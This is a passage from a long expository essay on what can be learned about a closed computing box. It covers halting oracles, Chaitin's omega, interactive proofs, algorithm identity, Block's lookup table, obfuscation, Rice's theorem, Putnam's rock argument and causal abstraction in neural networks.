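However, no Turing machine can calculate M exactly. The short programs that make the halting answers probable are slow, and there is no computable limit on how long the reasoner must wait for them. A real guardian could only approximate the theory, and would often not know which answer to expect.

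#### Chaitin's omega

The theory does much worse with Chaitin's number Ω. Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses determine its program, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A toy machine with four programs shows how knowing Ω can settle halting questions. Suppose the programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 halt. Coin tosses produce these two with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, so Ω is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows Ω can run all four programs at once and add up the probabilities of those that halt. When the total reaches 5/8, they know that 10 and 111 will run forever.

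For a real universal machine, the first n digits of Ω settle the halting question for every program of up to n digits in the same way. Chaitin proved that these digits can't be compressed further, since a program that prints the first n must have at least n digits, less a constant. M therefore gives them a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, and using it to predict each new digit works about as well as tossing a coin. Leitsch and colleagues note that total information and total randomness seem closely linked here. The halting answers are predictable because they spread the information in Ω very thinly.

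Suppose the visitors also sell a sheet listing what they say are the first thousand digits of Ω. Mathematicians have worked out the first 64 for one particular machine, and these match the sheet. The reasoner couldn't have predicted the digits on the sheet, but once he has read them, "the mathematicians' next digit will match the sheet" is a simple computable rule, and he comes to expect a match. In the same way, he can learn that Dai's box survives every check, even when he can't work out its next answer. But he can't learn from this theory that the box is also right about questions nobody will ever check, because all his hypotheses are about what he will observe.

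### Cross-examining the box

Finney asked whether any harder test, one that an NP solver couldn't pass, could give evidence of a real oracle. Computer scientists developed harder tests in the 1980s and early 1990s by letting the person who checks an answer ask further questions.

One example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs have the same shape if we can match their points so that the lines match too. If they have the same shape, the box can prove it by providing the matching. If they don't, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it, but the owner can test the box. He secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles the labels on its points and has the box identify which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs differ in shape, a powerful enough box can always answer correctly. If they have the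 same shape, the copy could equally well have come from either, so each answer has an even chance of being right, and the chance of twenty right answers in a row is less than one in a million.

This is an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with little computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier can check answers to every problem that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of tape that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Finney's example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is one of these problems. He thought a salesman couldn't be sure that the box's route was the best one, but an interactive proof could make the salesman almost sure. Most computer scientists believe that the full set of these problems extends well beyond NP. A Turing machine can still solve all of them, so a box that passes might be an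 ordinary computer of enormous power.

A verifier can check more if he questions two provers who can't communicate, as police do with two suspects in separate rooms. It then matters whether the provers share *entangled* particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no shared plan could produce, even though no message passes between them. In one game, the verifier sends each prover a 0 or a 1 at random, and each replies with a 0 or a 1. They win if their replies differ when both questions are 1 and match otherwise. Always replying 0 wins 75% of the time, which is the best they can do without entanglement. If they share entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time.

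Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, proved that such games can be built for the halting problem. They gave an efficient way to turn any program into a game for two entangled players. The players have a strategy that always wins if the program halts, but no strategy wins more than half the time if it never halts. They have since formalised the main statement in Lean.

Their proof begins with a family of easy games. In the nth game, the verifier runs the program for n steps, and the players win if it has halted. They then compress these games, so that a verifier can play a game that used to take 2ⁿ steps by doing only about n steps of work. Winnable games stay winnable after compression, and the others stay hard. Finally, they define a game that contains its own compressed version, which keeps the verifier's work small however long the program runs. The players need more entanglement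 to make up for the verifier's reduced work, and if the program never halts, no strategy, however large, can raise their chance of winning above one half.

Suppose the owner has two of the visitors' boxes, keeps them apart, and gets the answer "halts" for a program that would run for 10¹⁰⁰ years. He can't wait that long to check the answer, but he can play the game twenty times. If the program never halted, the boxes would have less than a one in a million chance of winning all twenty times.

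No similar test can show that a program never halts. Losing the game isn't evidence of this, since boxes that play badly lose whether the program halts or not. Nor can anyone design a second set of games that entangled players can win exactly when the program runs forever. If such games existed, a Turing machine could search for a good strategy in both games at once, trying more and more entanglement at increasing precision. One search would eventually succeed, and this would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

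The games therefore speed up the kind of confirmation that running the program could already provide. Winning them doesn't require an oracle, because when a program halts, an ordinary machine with enough time can find a strategy that wins as often as desired.

The result about "never halts" depends on how one defines entanglement. Ji and colleagues use the usual definition, in which each player has a separate physical system. In another definition, both players measure a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements doesn't matter. Lin (2025) proved in *MIP^co = coRE* that the result is reversed under this second definition, so a verifier can certify that a program never halts but not that it halts. An experiment could in principle show that nature allows more than the usual definition does. But the known game for testing this has around 10²⁰ possible questions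 and answers, which Lin considers impractical.

### What should the customers believe?

Dai's own first idea was to widen the range of hypotheses. If the guardian's theory were based on programs that can consult a halting oracle, the guardian could accept that the box is one. But the theory would then give probability zero to a device that solves the halting problem for those programs, and each further extension of this kind would have the same problem. Dai next tried counting every object that has a description in a formal set theory, with more weight for shorter descriptions. This still excludes a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true, because, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, the theory's language can't define truth for its own statements.

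In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai added an argument that applies to any probability distribution P. One can describe an object as "the first, in alphabetical order, to which P gives less than some extremely small probability". That description is short, so a theory that favours objects with short descriptions should give this one a reasonable probability, but by definition P doesn't. One commenter objected that the description can't be used to compute the object. Dai answered that we can't be sure the laws of physics rule out building a device that finds it.

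He seems right that no formal theory includes every hypothesis we might one day want. We can still include halting oracles, though it may take a long time to become convinced that a box is one. Suppose that describing the oracle takes 50 more digits than the instructions for counting the programs that halt. The computable explanations need only about one more digit each time the number of recorded answers doubles, so the oracle becomes the better explanation after about 2⁵⁰ answers. At one answer an hour, that would take over 100 billion years. A reasoner who rejects slow programs can decide much sooner. If a lookup table is the only program that could answer in time, each new hard question adds a digit to the table, so about 50 such questions are enough. The evidence for an oracle thus comes mostly from the box's speed, and its strength depends on which limits on speed the reasoner trusts.

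Another response is to judge the guardian only by its predictions. If a rival method of prediction is a program of k digits, Solomonoff's prior gives any record at least 2^−k times the probability that the rival does. So a rival that allows for oracles has only a limited advantage, even if the box is genuine. This is a good defence of the theory as a way to predict, and Dai asks whether it might be "good enough" for practical purposes. But the customers want to use answers they can't check. Someone who relies on the answer "never halts" needs it to be true, and correctly predicting that the box will print it doesn't show that it is true.

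The seller's claim can be tested even if it can't be verified, though some people deny that it has any testable content. If the box answers "never halts" and the program stops the next day, the claim is false. *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics list, mentions an argument against verification that Davis credits to the logician Dana Scott: no finite set of finite measurements could verify that a device solves the halting problem, so we could never know that it does. Svozil (2005), in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, says that verifying such a device comes down to the unsolved problem of induction.

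Scott's standard would also exclude most of science. One reply on the mailing list points out that if a well-tested physical theory explained why the device worked, we could be as confident in it as we are in quantum physics. An earlier message on the Church-Turing hypothesis objects that mathematicians would never accept a proof that relied on current physics, since physics might be wrong. They would be right not to call it a proof, but people already rely on current physics in the same way when they trust a calculator. Dai's customers have no theory that explains the box, and they can't check one against its contents as long as the visitors forbid them to open it.

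## Do two boxes with the same behaviour perform the same computation?

An owner can't learn everything about a box from its answers, but suppose he knew that two boxes give the same value for every argument. By the input-output criterion, they compute the same function, though they could arrive at its values in very different ways.

### Two ways to multiply

One box multiplies by repeated addition. To multiply 23 by 14, it starts from 0 and adds 23 fourteen times, passing through 23, 46, 69 and so on up to 322. The other box uses the column method taught in school. It multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, shifts the results into place and adds them: 12 + 80 + 30 + 200 = 322.

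With such small numbers the choice of method hardly matters. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019) compares the two methods for twenty-digit numbers. Repeated addition takes at least 10¹⁹ additions, while the column method takes at most 800 single-digit operations. A child taking two seconds per operation would finish in about half an hour. A computer that does a billion additions a second could need more than three thousand years to get the same product by repeated addition.

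The boxes also use their memory differently. The adding box has to store the number it is adding, a running total and a count of the additions still to do. The column box also needs the multiplication table for single digits. If it works as a child does on paper, it writes out twenty rows of figures before it adds them.

A third method is faster still for long numbers. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that doubling the number of digits must quadruple the work, as it does with the column method. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had proved him wrong. For 23 × 14, Karatsuba's method needs three products instead of four: 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 11, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. With this method, doubling the number of digits only triples the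 work. The programming language Python uses the column method for shorter numbers and switches to Karatsuba's at about 1000 binary digits, but you can't tell from the products where the switch happens.

### Function or procedure?

The adding box and the column box perform the same computation if a computation is a function, but different ones if it is a procedure. Deutsch's "computational equivalence" follows the first view. Many of the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys are closer to the second, because they require a system's changes of state to match the steps of a program as well as its results.

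The function answer works for closed boxes because it requires no knowledge of the steps. But it ignores whether the product takes half an hour or three thousand years to compute, which matters a great deal in practice.

The procedure answer has a different problem, because it requires a way to tell when two procedures are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can settle this. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, a modern version divides 48 by 18 and keeps the remainder, 12, then divides 18 by 12 and keeps 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6. A version closer to what Euclid wrote keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger, which gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

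People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. Comparing the Turing machines doesn't help, because a machine that writes numbers as rows of 1s would naturally divide by repeated subtraction, and the difference between the two versions disappears. Blass and colleagues add that the answer can depend on what someone wants the algorithm for, and that a series of tiny changes can turn one algorithm into a quite different one with no obvious point at which it stops being the same.

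This shows that "same procedure" is vague, as "same colour" is, but some cases are still clear. Doing 10¹⁹ additions is plainly a different procedure from doing 800 operations on digits. So "computation" can reasonably mean either the function or the procedure, provided one says which. Some philosophers think the function alone can't be enough to judge whether a system is intelligent.

### Block's look-up table

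The best-known argument for this is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which criticises a definition of intelligence based on Turing's 1950 test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first improved the definition, making intelligence the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

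Block then describes a machine that meets this definition. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for someone to type in an hour. A large team of programmers records every such string in which the even-numbered sentences are sensible replies to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

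The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent by the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block objects to calling a machine intelligent when its process is as simple as searching a list. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block does allow for minds unlike ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and wrote as we do but their minds worked differently. He also accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own, since engineers might build one that learns and solves problems for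 itself.

Block's argument is about intelligence and doesn't settle what "computation" means. Someone could accept it and still say that the table computes the same function as a person who would give the same replies, as long as they hold that intelligence depends on more than the function. The argument also assumes that the list-searcher is unintelligent. This seems safe, but a committed behaviourist could reject it.

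### Could anyone build the table?

A look-up table can replace any procedure that has finitely many inputs, but it may take up far more storage. Turing's Manchester program, which turned one sixteen-figure number into another, took up an eighth of a kilobyte. A table that replaced it would have 10¹⁶ entries of about 53 binary digits each, or about 66 million gigabytes.

Even so, a present-day data centre could store that table on about 3300 disks of 20 terabytes each. A computer writing a billion entries a second could fill it in about four months, though it would need some other procedure to work out the entries. But a table of products for all pairs of twenty-digit numbers would have 10⁴⁰ entries, and at one silicon atom per entry it would weigh about 470 billion tonnes.

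Block's table is even larger. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson stresses that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. On Block's figures, each extra sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) repeats Aaronson's point that the table, though too large for the observable universe, is still finite.

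One reply to Block is therefore that nobody will ever meet his machine, so we can safely judge real systems by their behaviour. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because the definition was meant to define intelligence itself, and a definition fails if it gives the wrong result in any possible case. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller, such as storing the strings as a tree so that shared beginnings appear only once, or limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but he admits that these only postpone the explosion in size.

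He is right that physical limits can't fix a faulty definition. But the reply is useful for judging evidence, because a box the size of a suitcase can't contain Block's table. We are then relying on the box's size and the laws of physics as well as on its answers.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to include such a limit in the definition, so that sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. A large table might pass a short test if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail, since our brains may also use methods that would become hopelessly slow on longer tasks.

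### What a stopwatch can reveal

The owner of the two multiplying boxes can probably tell them apart by timing them. Suppose the adding box always computes a × b by adding up b copies of a. It then needs a million additions for 3 × 1,000,000 but only three for 1,000,000 × 3. The column box needs seven single-digit products in either order. A box with a table of products would take about the same time for every pair.

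A slow reply reveals little about how a box computes, because a box that uses a fast method can delay its answer. A fast reply is stronger evidence because it rules out methods that would take too long. If a box multiplies two large twenty-digit numbers within a second, it has not done 10¹⁹ additions one after another, unless its parts are far faster than any we know.

Energy use can also reveal which procedure a device follows. Many devices that protect secrets raise a number to a power, using the secret key as the exponent. A common method goes through the key's binary digits, squaring the result at every digit and doing an extra multiplication at every 1. The extra multiplication takes time and draws current. In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an observer can recover secret keys from timing alone, and in 1999 he and two colleagues did the same with power consumption.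 Engineers now try to write such programs to do the same operations whatever the key is.

All of this goes beyond the input-output criterion, which considers only a box's answers and not how long it takes or how warm it gets. It is more natural to treat the time as evidence about what happens inside the box than as part of its output. If the time were part of the output, the adding box would answer 23 × 14 with "322, after 14 microseconds". The two boxes would then no longer agree on every input, and slowing down a box's clock would change the function it computes even though it followed the same steps.

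### What a program's text gives away

Suppose the owner of a box gets the text of the program it runs. He can run the program himself, so he learns at least as much as he could by trying inputs on the box. Software companies would like him to learn no more than that, because they want to sell programs without revealing how they work. They could use an *obfuscator*, which makes a program's text unintelligible without changing what the program does or making it very much longer or slower. Ideally, whatever someone could efficiently work out from the new text, they could also efficiently work out by trying inputs on a closed box that runs it.

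Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two secret strings, a and b, each made of k random binary digits, and two programs:

- C prints b if its input is a, and otherwise prints k zeros.
- D takes the text of another program as its input, runs that program on a, and prints 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. (It gives up after a set number of steps, so it always stops.)

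Someone who has the texts of both programs can run D on the text of C without understanding either text, and D prints 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the texts, because scrambling doesn't change what the programs do.

Someone who has C and D only as closed boxes has no text of C to give to D, so he has to guess a to tell C from a program Z that prints zeros for every input. If k is 100, each guess has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of being right, so in practice he can't tell C and Z apart. The person with the texts can do so at once, because D prints 0 when given the text of Z.

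Barak and colleagues get the same result with a single program by joining C and D, with an extra digit at the start of the input to select between them. The reader of the text separates the two halves and runs one with the other as its input. The result holds even though the questioner can ask whether the program stops within any given number of steps.

Circuits are harder because a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed size, and the description of C may be too long for D to take in. The redesigned D therefore supplies the digits of a in encrypted form and helps the reader work through C on the encrypted digits, one gate at a time. This version assumes that one-way functions exist. It leads to a family of circuits whose original design anyone can quickly reconstruct from any circuit that computes the same function. An efficient observer who can only choose inputs and see outputs cannot guess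 even one particular digit of information about the design noticeably better than chance.

Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and for many functions the program's text reveals nothing that its behaviour doesn't. The lamp box is one of these cases, since anyone can write a program for AND after asking four questions. They also note that if size didn't matter, a complete list of a circuit's values would hide everything except the values. A look-up table therefore completely hides the procedure that filled it. The reader of C succeeds because the text is short enough to give to another program as input.

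Program length is also what matters when computing time is unlimited. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, compare a machine that receives a program with one that receives, on an endless tape, all the values of the function the program computes. They prove that in a wide range of cases the program adds only one useful piece of information, an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for that function. Turing gave his challengers a limit of this kind when he told them how much storage his program used.

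### Rice's theorem

Even with a program's text, one can't always find out what the program computes. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can determine, from a program's text, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all the functions that programs can compute have that property or none do.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) begins with the function that adds 1 to a number. Suppose a method could always determine whether a program computes this function. To find out whether a program p stops on an input j, we would write a new program that takes a number n, runs p on j, ignores the result and then prints n + 1. If p stops on j, the new program adds 1 to every number. If p doesn't stop on j, the new program never prints anything. Applying the method to the new program would therefore show whether p stops on j.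 This would solve the halting problem, which no method can do, so the supposed method can't exist.

The same method works for any other property that some of these functions have and others lack. We can assume that the function with no values, which a program computes by never stopping, lacks the property, because otherwise we can use the opposite property. We choose a program g whose function has the property, and write a new program that runs p on j and then does whatever g does. The new program's function has the property exactly when p stops on j.

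It follows that no general method can determine from the text of two programs whether they agree on every input. If one could, we could find out whether any program adds 1 by comparing it with one that does. A proof may be easy in particular cases, as it is for the two ways of multiplying. But the owner of two boxes may be unable to establish that they compute the same function, even with the complete text of both programs.

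Rice's theorem limits what anyone can learn from a program's text, but it is compatible with Barak and colleagues' result about obfuscators, which shows that a text can reveal more than a box. The theorem is about methods that have to work for every program, with no limit on time. The reader of C only has to tell it from Z, and his advantage is speed, because a questioner with unlimited time could try all 2ᵏ strings until he found a. Rice's theorem also covers only properties of the function, so it doesn't prevent anyone from reading a text and seeing that the program multiplies by columns, or from running it to see whether it stops within a hundred steps.

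The theorem doesn't apply to a circuit with finitely many inputs, since one can try them all. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed an efficient counterpart, which *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the Black-Box Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, anyone who can efficiently decide a property of a function from any circuit for it can also do so by choosing inputs and seeing only the outputs, if they know an upper limit on the circuit's size. The circuits that defeat obfuscators don't refute the hypothesis, because the reader of those circuits knows that they come from a special family.

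If the hypothesis is true, P is not equal to NP. If P equalled NP, someone with the circuit diagram of a combination lock could quickly find out whether any combination opens it, but someone who could only try combinations still could not, even if they knew the circuit's size.

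## Does looking inside the box settle what it computes?

If the owner opens his box, he will probably find wires at various voltages, gears, or living cells rather than a program's text. To say which abstract machine they implement, he has to match their physical states with the machine's states, and the answer depends heavily on which ways of matching he allows.

The *simple mapping account* allows any of them. On this account, a physical system implements a machine if we can match the system's states with the machine's so that the transitions agree. Whenever the machine would go from one state to another, the system must go from a physical state matched with the first to one matched with the second. Several physical states may be matched with one machine state, just as many brightnesses of the lamp count as lit.

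### A rock that runs 0101

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the simple mapping account to a rock warming in the morning sun. Suppose the rock's temperature rises one degree at a time from 20 to 23. A NOT gate whose output becomes its next input alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If we match 20 and 22 degrees with 0, and 21 and 23 degrees with 1, the rock goes through 0101 and its transitions agree with the gate's, so the rock implements the gate under this account. For any other machine that runs without input, a different matching would take the rock through that machine's first four states.

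The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss had already raised a similar worry about a pail of water. So much happens among its molecules that some of their activity might briefly match a program for a human mind by chance.

### Putnam's construction

In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had proposed the simple mapping account in the 1960s, turned such examples into a general argument that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996) goes through the construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

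1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from the changing world outside always alter some detail of it.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call this collection s₁. Do the same for each later minute, up to s₇. By step 1, no total state belongs to two collections.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever its total state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆.
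4. Match *a* with A and *b* with B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires.

To match another automaton, we only need to group the rock's states differently. If the automaton cycles through three states, we put s₁ with s₄ and s₇, s₂ with s₅, and s₃ with s₆. The rock only has to never repeat a state, but we must work out the automaton's run before we can draw up the groups.

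Putnam didn't think we could treat inputs and outputs so freely, because our purposes usually restrict what counts as an input. A rock that doesn't respond to typing can't implement a machine that does. For automata with inputs and outputs, he therefore claimed only that a system implements every automaton whose behaviour it shares. As before, the method is to match the system's internal state at each step with the state the automaton would be in, given the inputs so far.

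This weaker claim is still surprising. Chalmers imagines two automata that always print 0. One does nothing else. The other receives a number, does a long calculation to test whether it is prime, and prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, any system that implements the first also implements the second. Likewise, the box that multiplies by repeated addition would also be multiplying by columns, since both methods give the same answers.

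If that were so, the owner would gain nothing by opening his box. It would implement exactly the automata that share its behaviour, so he would be back with the input-output criterion. Putnam drew a parallel conclusion about minds. If every system with the right behaviour also has the right internal organisation, then behaviour alone settles which mental states a system has, and functionalism turns into behaviourism.

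The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less detailed argument. He said that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word-processing program. He thought observers assign computation to a system, and that it isn't part of the system's physics. His claim goes further than saying a gate can be called either AND or OR, because Ann and Ben still agree about how the lamp responds to the switches.

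### Which mappings count?

Copeland objected in 1996 that such mappings are made after the fact. He argued that to describe a rock as a computer, we must first choose its states and match them with the machine's, then keep that matching fixed while we check whether their later states agree. Putnam starts with the automaton's run and divides the rock's history to fit it. Copeland's requirement excludes any mapping that needs a record of what the rock did, but not the mapping "even degrees are 0 and odd degrees are 1", which anyone could write down in advance.

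Copeland and Chalmers also require the match to hold for what the system would have done under other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun, the warming rock might have stayed at 21 degrees, whereas the NOT gate never stays at 1. The match must also cover states the machine didn't reach. Chalmers says Putnam's rock reproduces only an automaton's trace, the states it goes through on one run, while the automaton's table also specifies what would follow from all the others. The rock fails a related causal test because the sun, rather than the rock's being at 20 degrees, causes it to reach 21.

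Not everyone accepts that it matters how a system would behave in situations that never arise. Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, arguing only that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Chalmers himself mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a conscious system, the system would no longer respond correctly to something that isn't happening, but it is hard to believe that this could change what it is experiencing. The puzzle seems less serious for computation, because whether the lamp box computes AND already depends on how it would respond to settings that nobody tries.

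A rock can still meet these requirements if it contains a clock, which goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. The dial accounts for states that the automaton doesn't reach on the actual run, because the same clock readings can stand for a different run when the dial is in a different position. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without input. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe anything interesting, since each can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop.

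Automata with inputs require more of a physical system, but Chalmers finds that a recorder is enough. Take a box that always prints 0 and add a dial and a device that lists every input it receives. Each history of inputs produces a different list, so we can match each list with the state the prime-testing automaton would be in after that history. The box now implements the prime-tester, even for inputs it never received. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way to avoid it as long as each state of the automaton is a single undivided item.

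#### Separate parts

His solution is to use automata whose states have parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each part of the automaton must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require, whatever combination of states they start in.

Suppose an automaton has two cells that swap values at every step, so that 1, 0 becomes 0, 1. Its cells correspond to the left and right halves of a rock, with warm as 1 and cool as 0. If the left half starts warm and the right half cool, they should exchange temperatures. Instead, heat flows between them until both are about equally warm. Relabelling doesn't help, because a rock that starts the other way round ends up in the same condition, while the automaton keeps the two cases distinct.

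The requirement still has a loophole. If every part kept a complete record of all the parts, we could match the records with whatever the automaton required, as we did with the list of inputs. For an automaton with three parts, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, so no practical system could work this way. Chalmers would still like to exclude such systems, but he leaves open how to do it. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move a stored value from one place in memory to another.

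#### Similar states

Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that physical states mapped to the same machine state must be physically alike. This excludes the warming rock, because its mapping groups 20 degrees with 22 but leaves out 21, which lies between them. It also excludes Putnam's groups of unrelated minutes. Chalmers had doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups. His doubt is reasonable, but the line need not be sharp to exclude Putnam's rock.

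According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a more precise condition in 2024, that each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the machine state it stands for. The rock's temperature carries too much. At 22 degrees we know that the rock has reached its second 0, but we can't tell from the symbol 0 whether it is the first or the second. In a real NOT gate, the voltage that stands for 0 is the same each time.

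Anderson and Piccinini argue that their account includes what was right in the earlier replies, but one still has to choose which physical quantities to consider. A chip warms up as it runs, so its temperature also indicates how far the computation has got. The account seems to explain why temperature is a poor choice, and presumably we should look at the chip's voltages instead, but then it matters how we know which of the two carries the computation.

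Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, adds that transitions between groups of physical states must survive noise. The rock fails this test too, since a passing cloud can interrupt its sequence of states.

Searle's wall fails most of these tests. Even if its states over some period matched a run of WordStar, there is no reason to think they would have changed in the right way if the user had pressed a different key. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, so an observer can choose between several true descriptions of a system, but he says that the truth of each description is objective.

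### Changing what is inside

If a box must have the right causes inside it, we can test for them by changing something and seeing what follows. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea precise and apply it to artificial neural networks. These networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on the result, usually after some further adjustment. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. So even the people who built a network may not know what procedure it follows, although they can read and change every value inside it.

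Geiger and colleagues start from a small circuit of XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄. Gate B₁ compares the first two, gate B₂ compares the last two, and gate C compares B₁ with B₂. The circuit determines whether two pairs show the same relation. Psychologists have given this task to children and chimpanzees. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and also for two different shapes and two different faces, because neither pair matches.

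An *intervention* holds a part at a chosen value, whatever its own inputs are. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. If we now hold B₂ at 0, C changes to 1.

The network that implements this circuit has four inputs, two rows of four units and one output. Every unit after the inputs replaces a negative result with 0. The first row computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the first two units are both 0; if x₁ and x₂ differ, one of the two units is 1. These two units together correspond to B₁, and the other two to B₂. The second row computes p − q, q − p, p and q, where *p* is the sum of the first pair of units and *q* is the sum of the second pair. The output adds the first two values and subtracts 0.99 times each of the last two. An output of 0 means that C is 1, and a positive output means that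 C is 0.

| With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 | First row | Second row | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| last two units of the first row held at 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second line is the network's version of holding B₂ at 0, and C changes as it does in the circuit. For the network to implement the circuit, the two must agree in this way for every input and every intervention on the circuit's parts. The test uses only values that some input could produce. For example, no input sets the last two units both to 1, so the test leaves out that combination, and the network's answer could differ from the circuit's if someone forced it.

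Interventions can distinguish boxes that give the same output for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that gives the same answers. Its first part, D₁, determines whether the first pair matches, but its second part, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Holding D₁ fixed has no effect on the output, whereas holding B₁ fixed in the first circuit can change it, so an owner who can reach these parts could tell which circuit he has.

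Trained networks are rarely so tidy, because they often spread a single piece of information over many units. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others trained a network on the task with two pairs and could not match groups of its units with B₁ and B₂. They succeeded after rotating the space of the units' values, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of the units' values. Geiger and colleagues therefore let us apply a *translation*, a reversible recoding of the system's variables, before comparing the system with an algorithm.

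However, a translation can also make the two circuits equivalent. In the second circuit, we can rename D₁ as B₁ and let B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are the same. Holding the new B₁ at 1 then means holding D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ so that it compares only the last two inputs. If we count both changes as a single intervention, the second circuit implements the first.

### Any algorithm in any network

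Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the recoding, a neural network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts and all digital images of a given size can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different values in it.
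- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the units that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

The recoding can do this because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. It computes from the input the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and assigns that value to one of the new variables. If an experimenter replaces this value with one from another input, the recoding has to turn the mixture back into values for the network's actual units. There are always enough values from which the rest of the network will produce the answer the algorithm requires, so the recoding can map the mixture to those. The recoding therefore carries out the algorithm's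 computation itself, as the person setting the switches did when he worked out XOR before touching the lamp box.

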